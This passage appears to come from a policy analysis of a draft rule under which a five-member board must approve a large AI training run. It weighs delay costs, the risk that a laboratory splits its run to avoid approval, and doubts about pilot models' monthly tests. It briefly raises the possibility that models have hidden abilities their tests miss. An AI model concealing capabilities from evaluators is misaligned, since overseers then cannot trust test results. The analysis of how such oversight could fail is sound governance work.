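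The draft's answer is clear but may be wrong. With the voting figures used earlier for a five-member board, a four-vote rule would delay about a quarter of safe models. If the idle processors cost $1.5 million a day, a year's delay would cost almost $550 million, although the ministry could lend the processors to other researchers. The year is useful only if someone knows how to produce the missing evidence. If nobody does, the program will end because of a question that science could not yet answer, and its supporters will say that no laboratory could have passed.

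The laboratory might also avoid needing approval by splitting the large run into several smaller ones. The draft should therefore count all the computing power that goes into a model, including what was used on earlier versions. Parliament could replace the board or pass a law to start the run, and the draft cannot prevent either.

The pilot models would remain regardless of what the board decided. They passed their monthly tests, but the disagreement over hidden abilities casts doubt on those results too. The draft does not specify whether public agencies already using a pilot model should switch it off.
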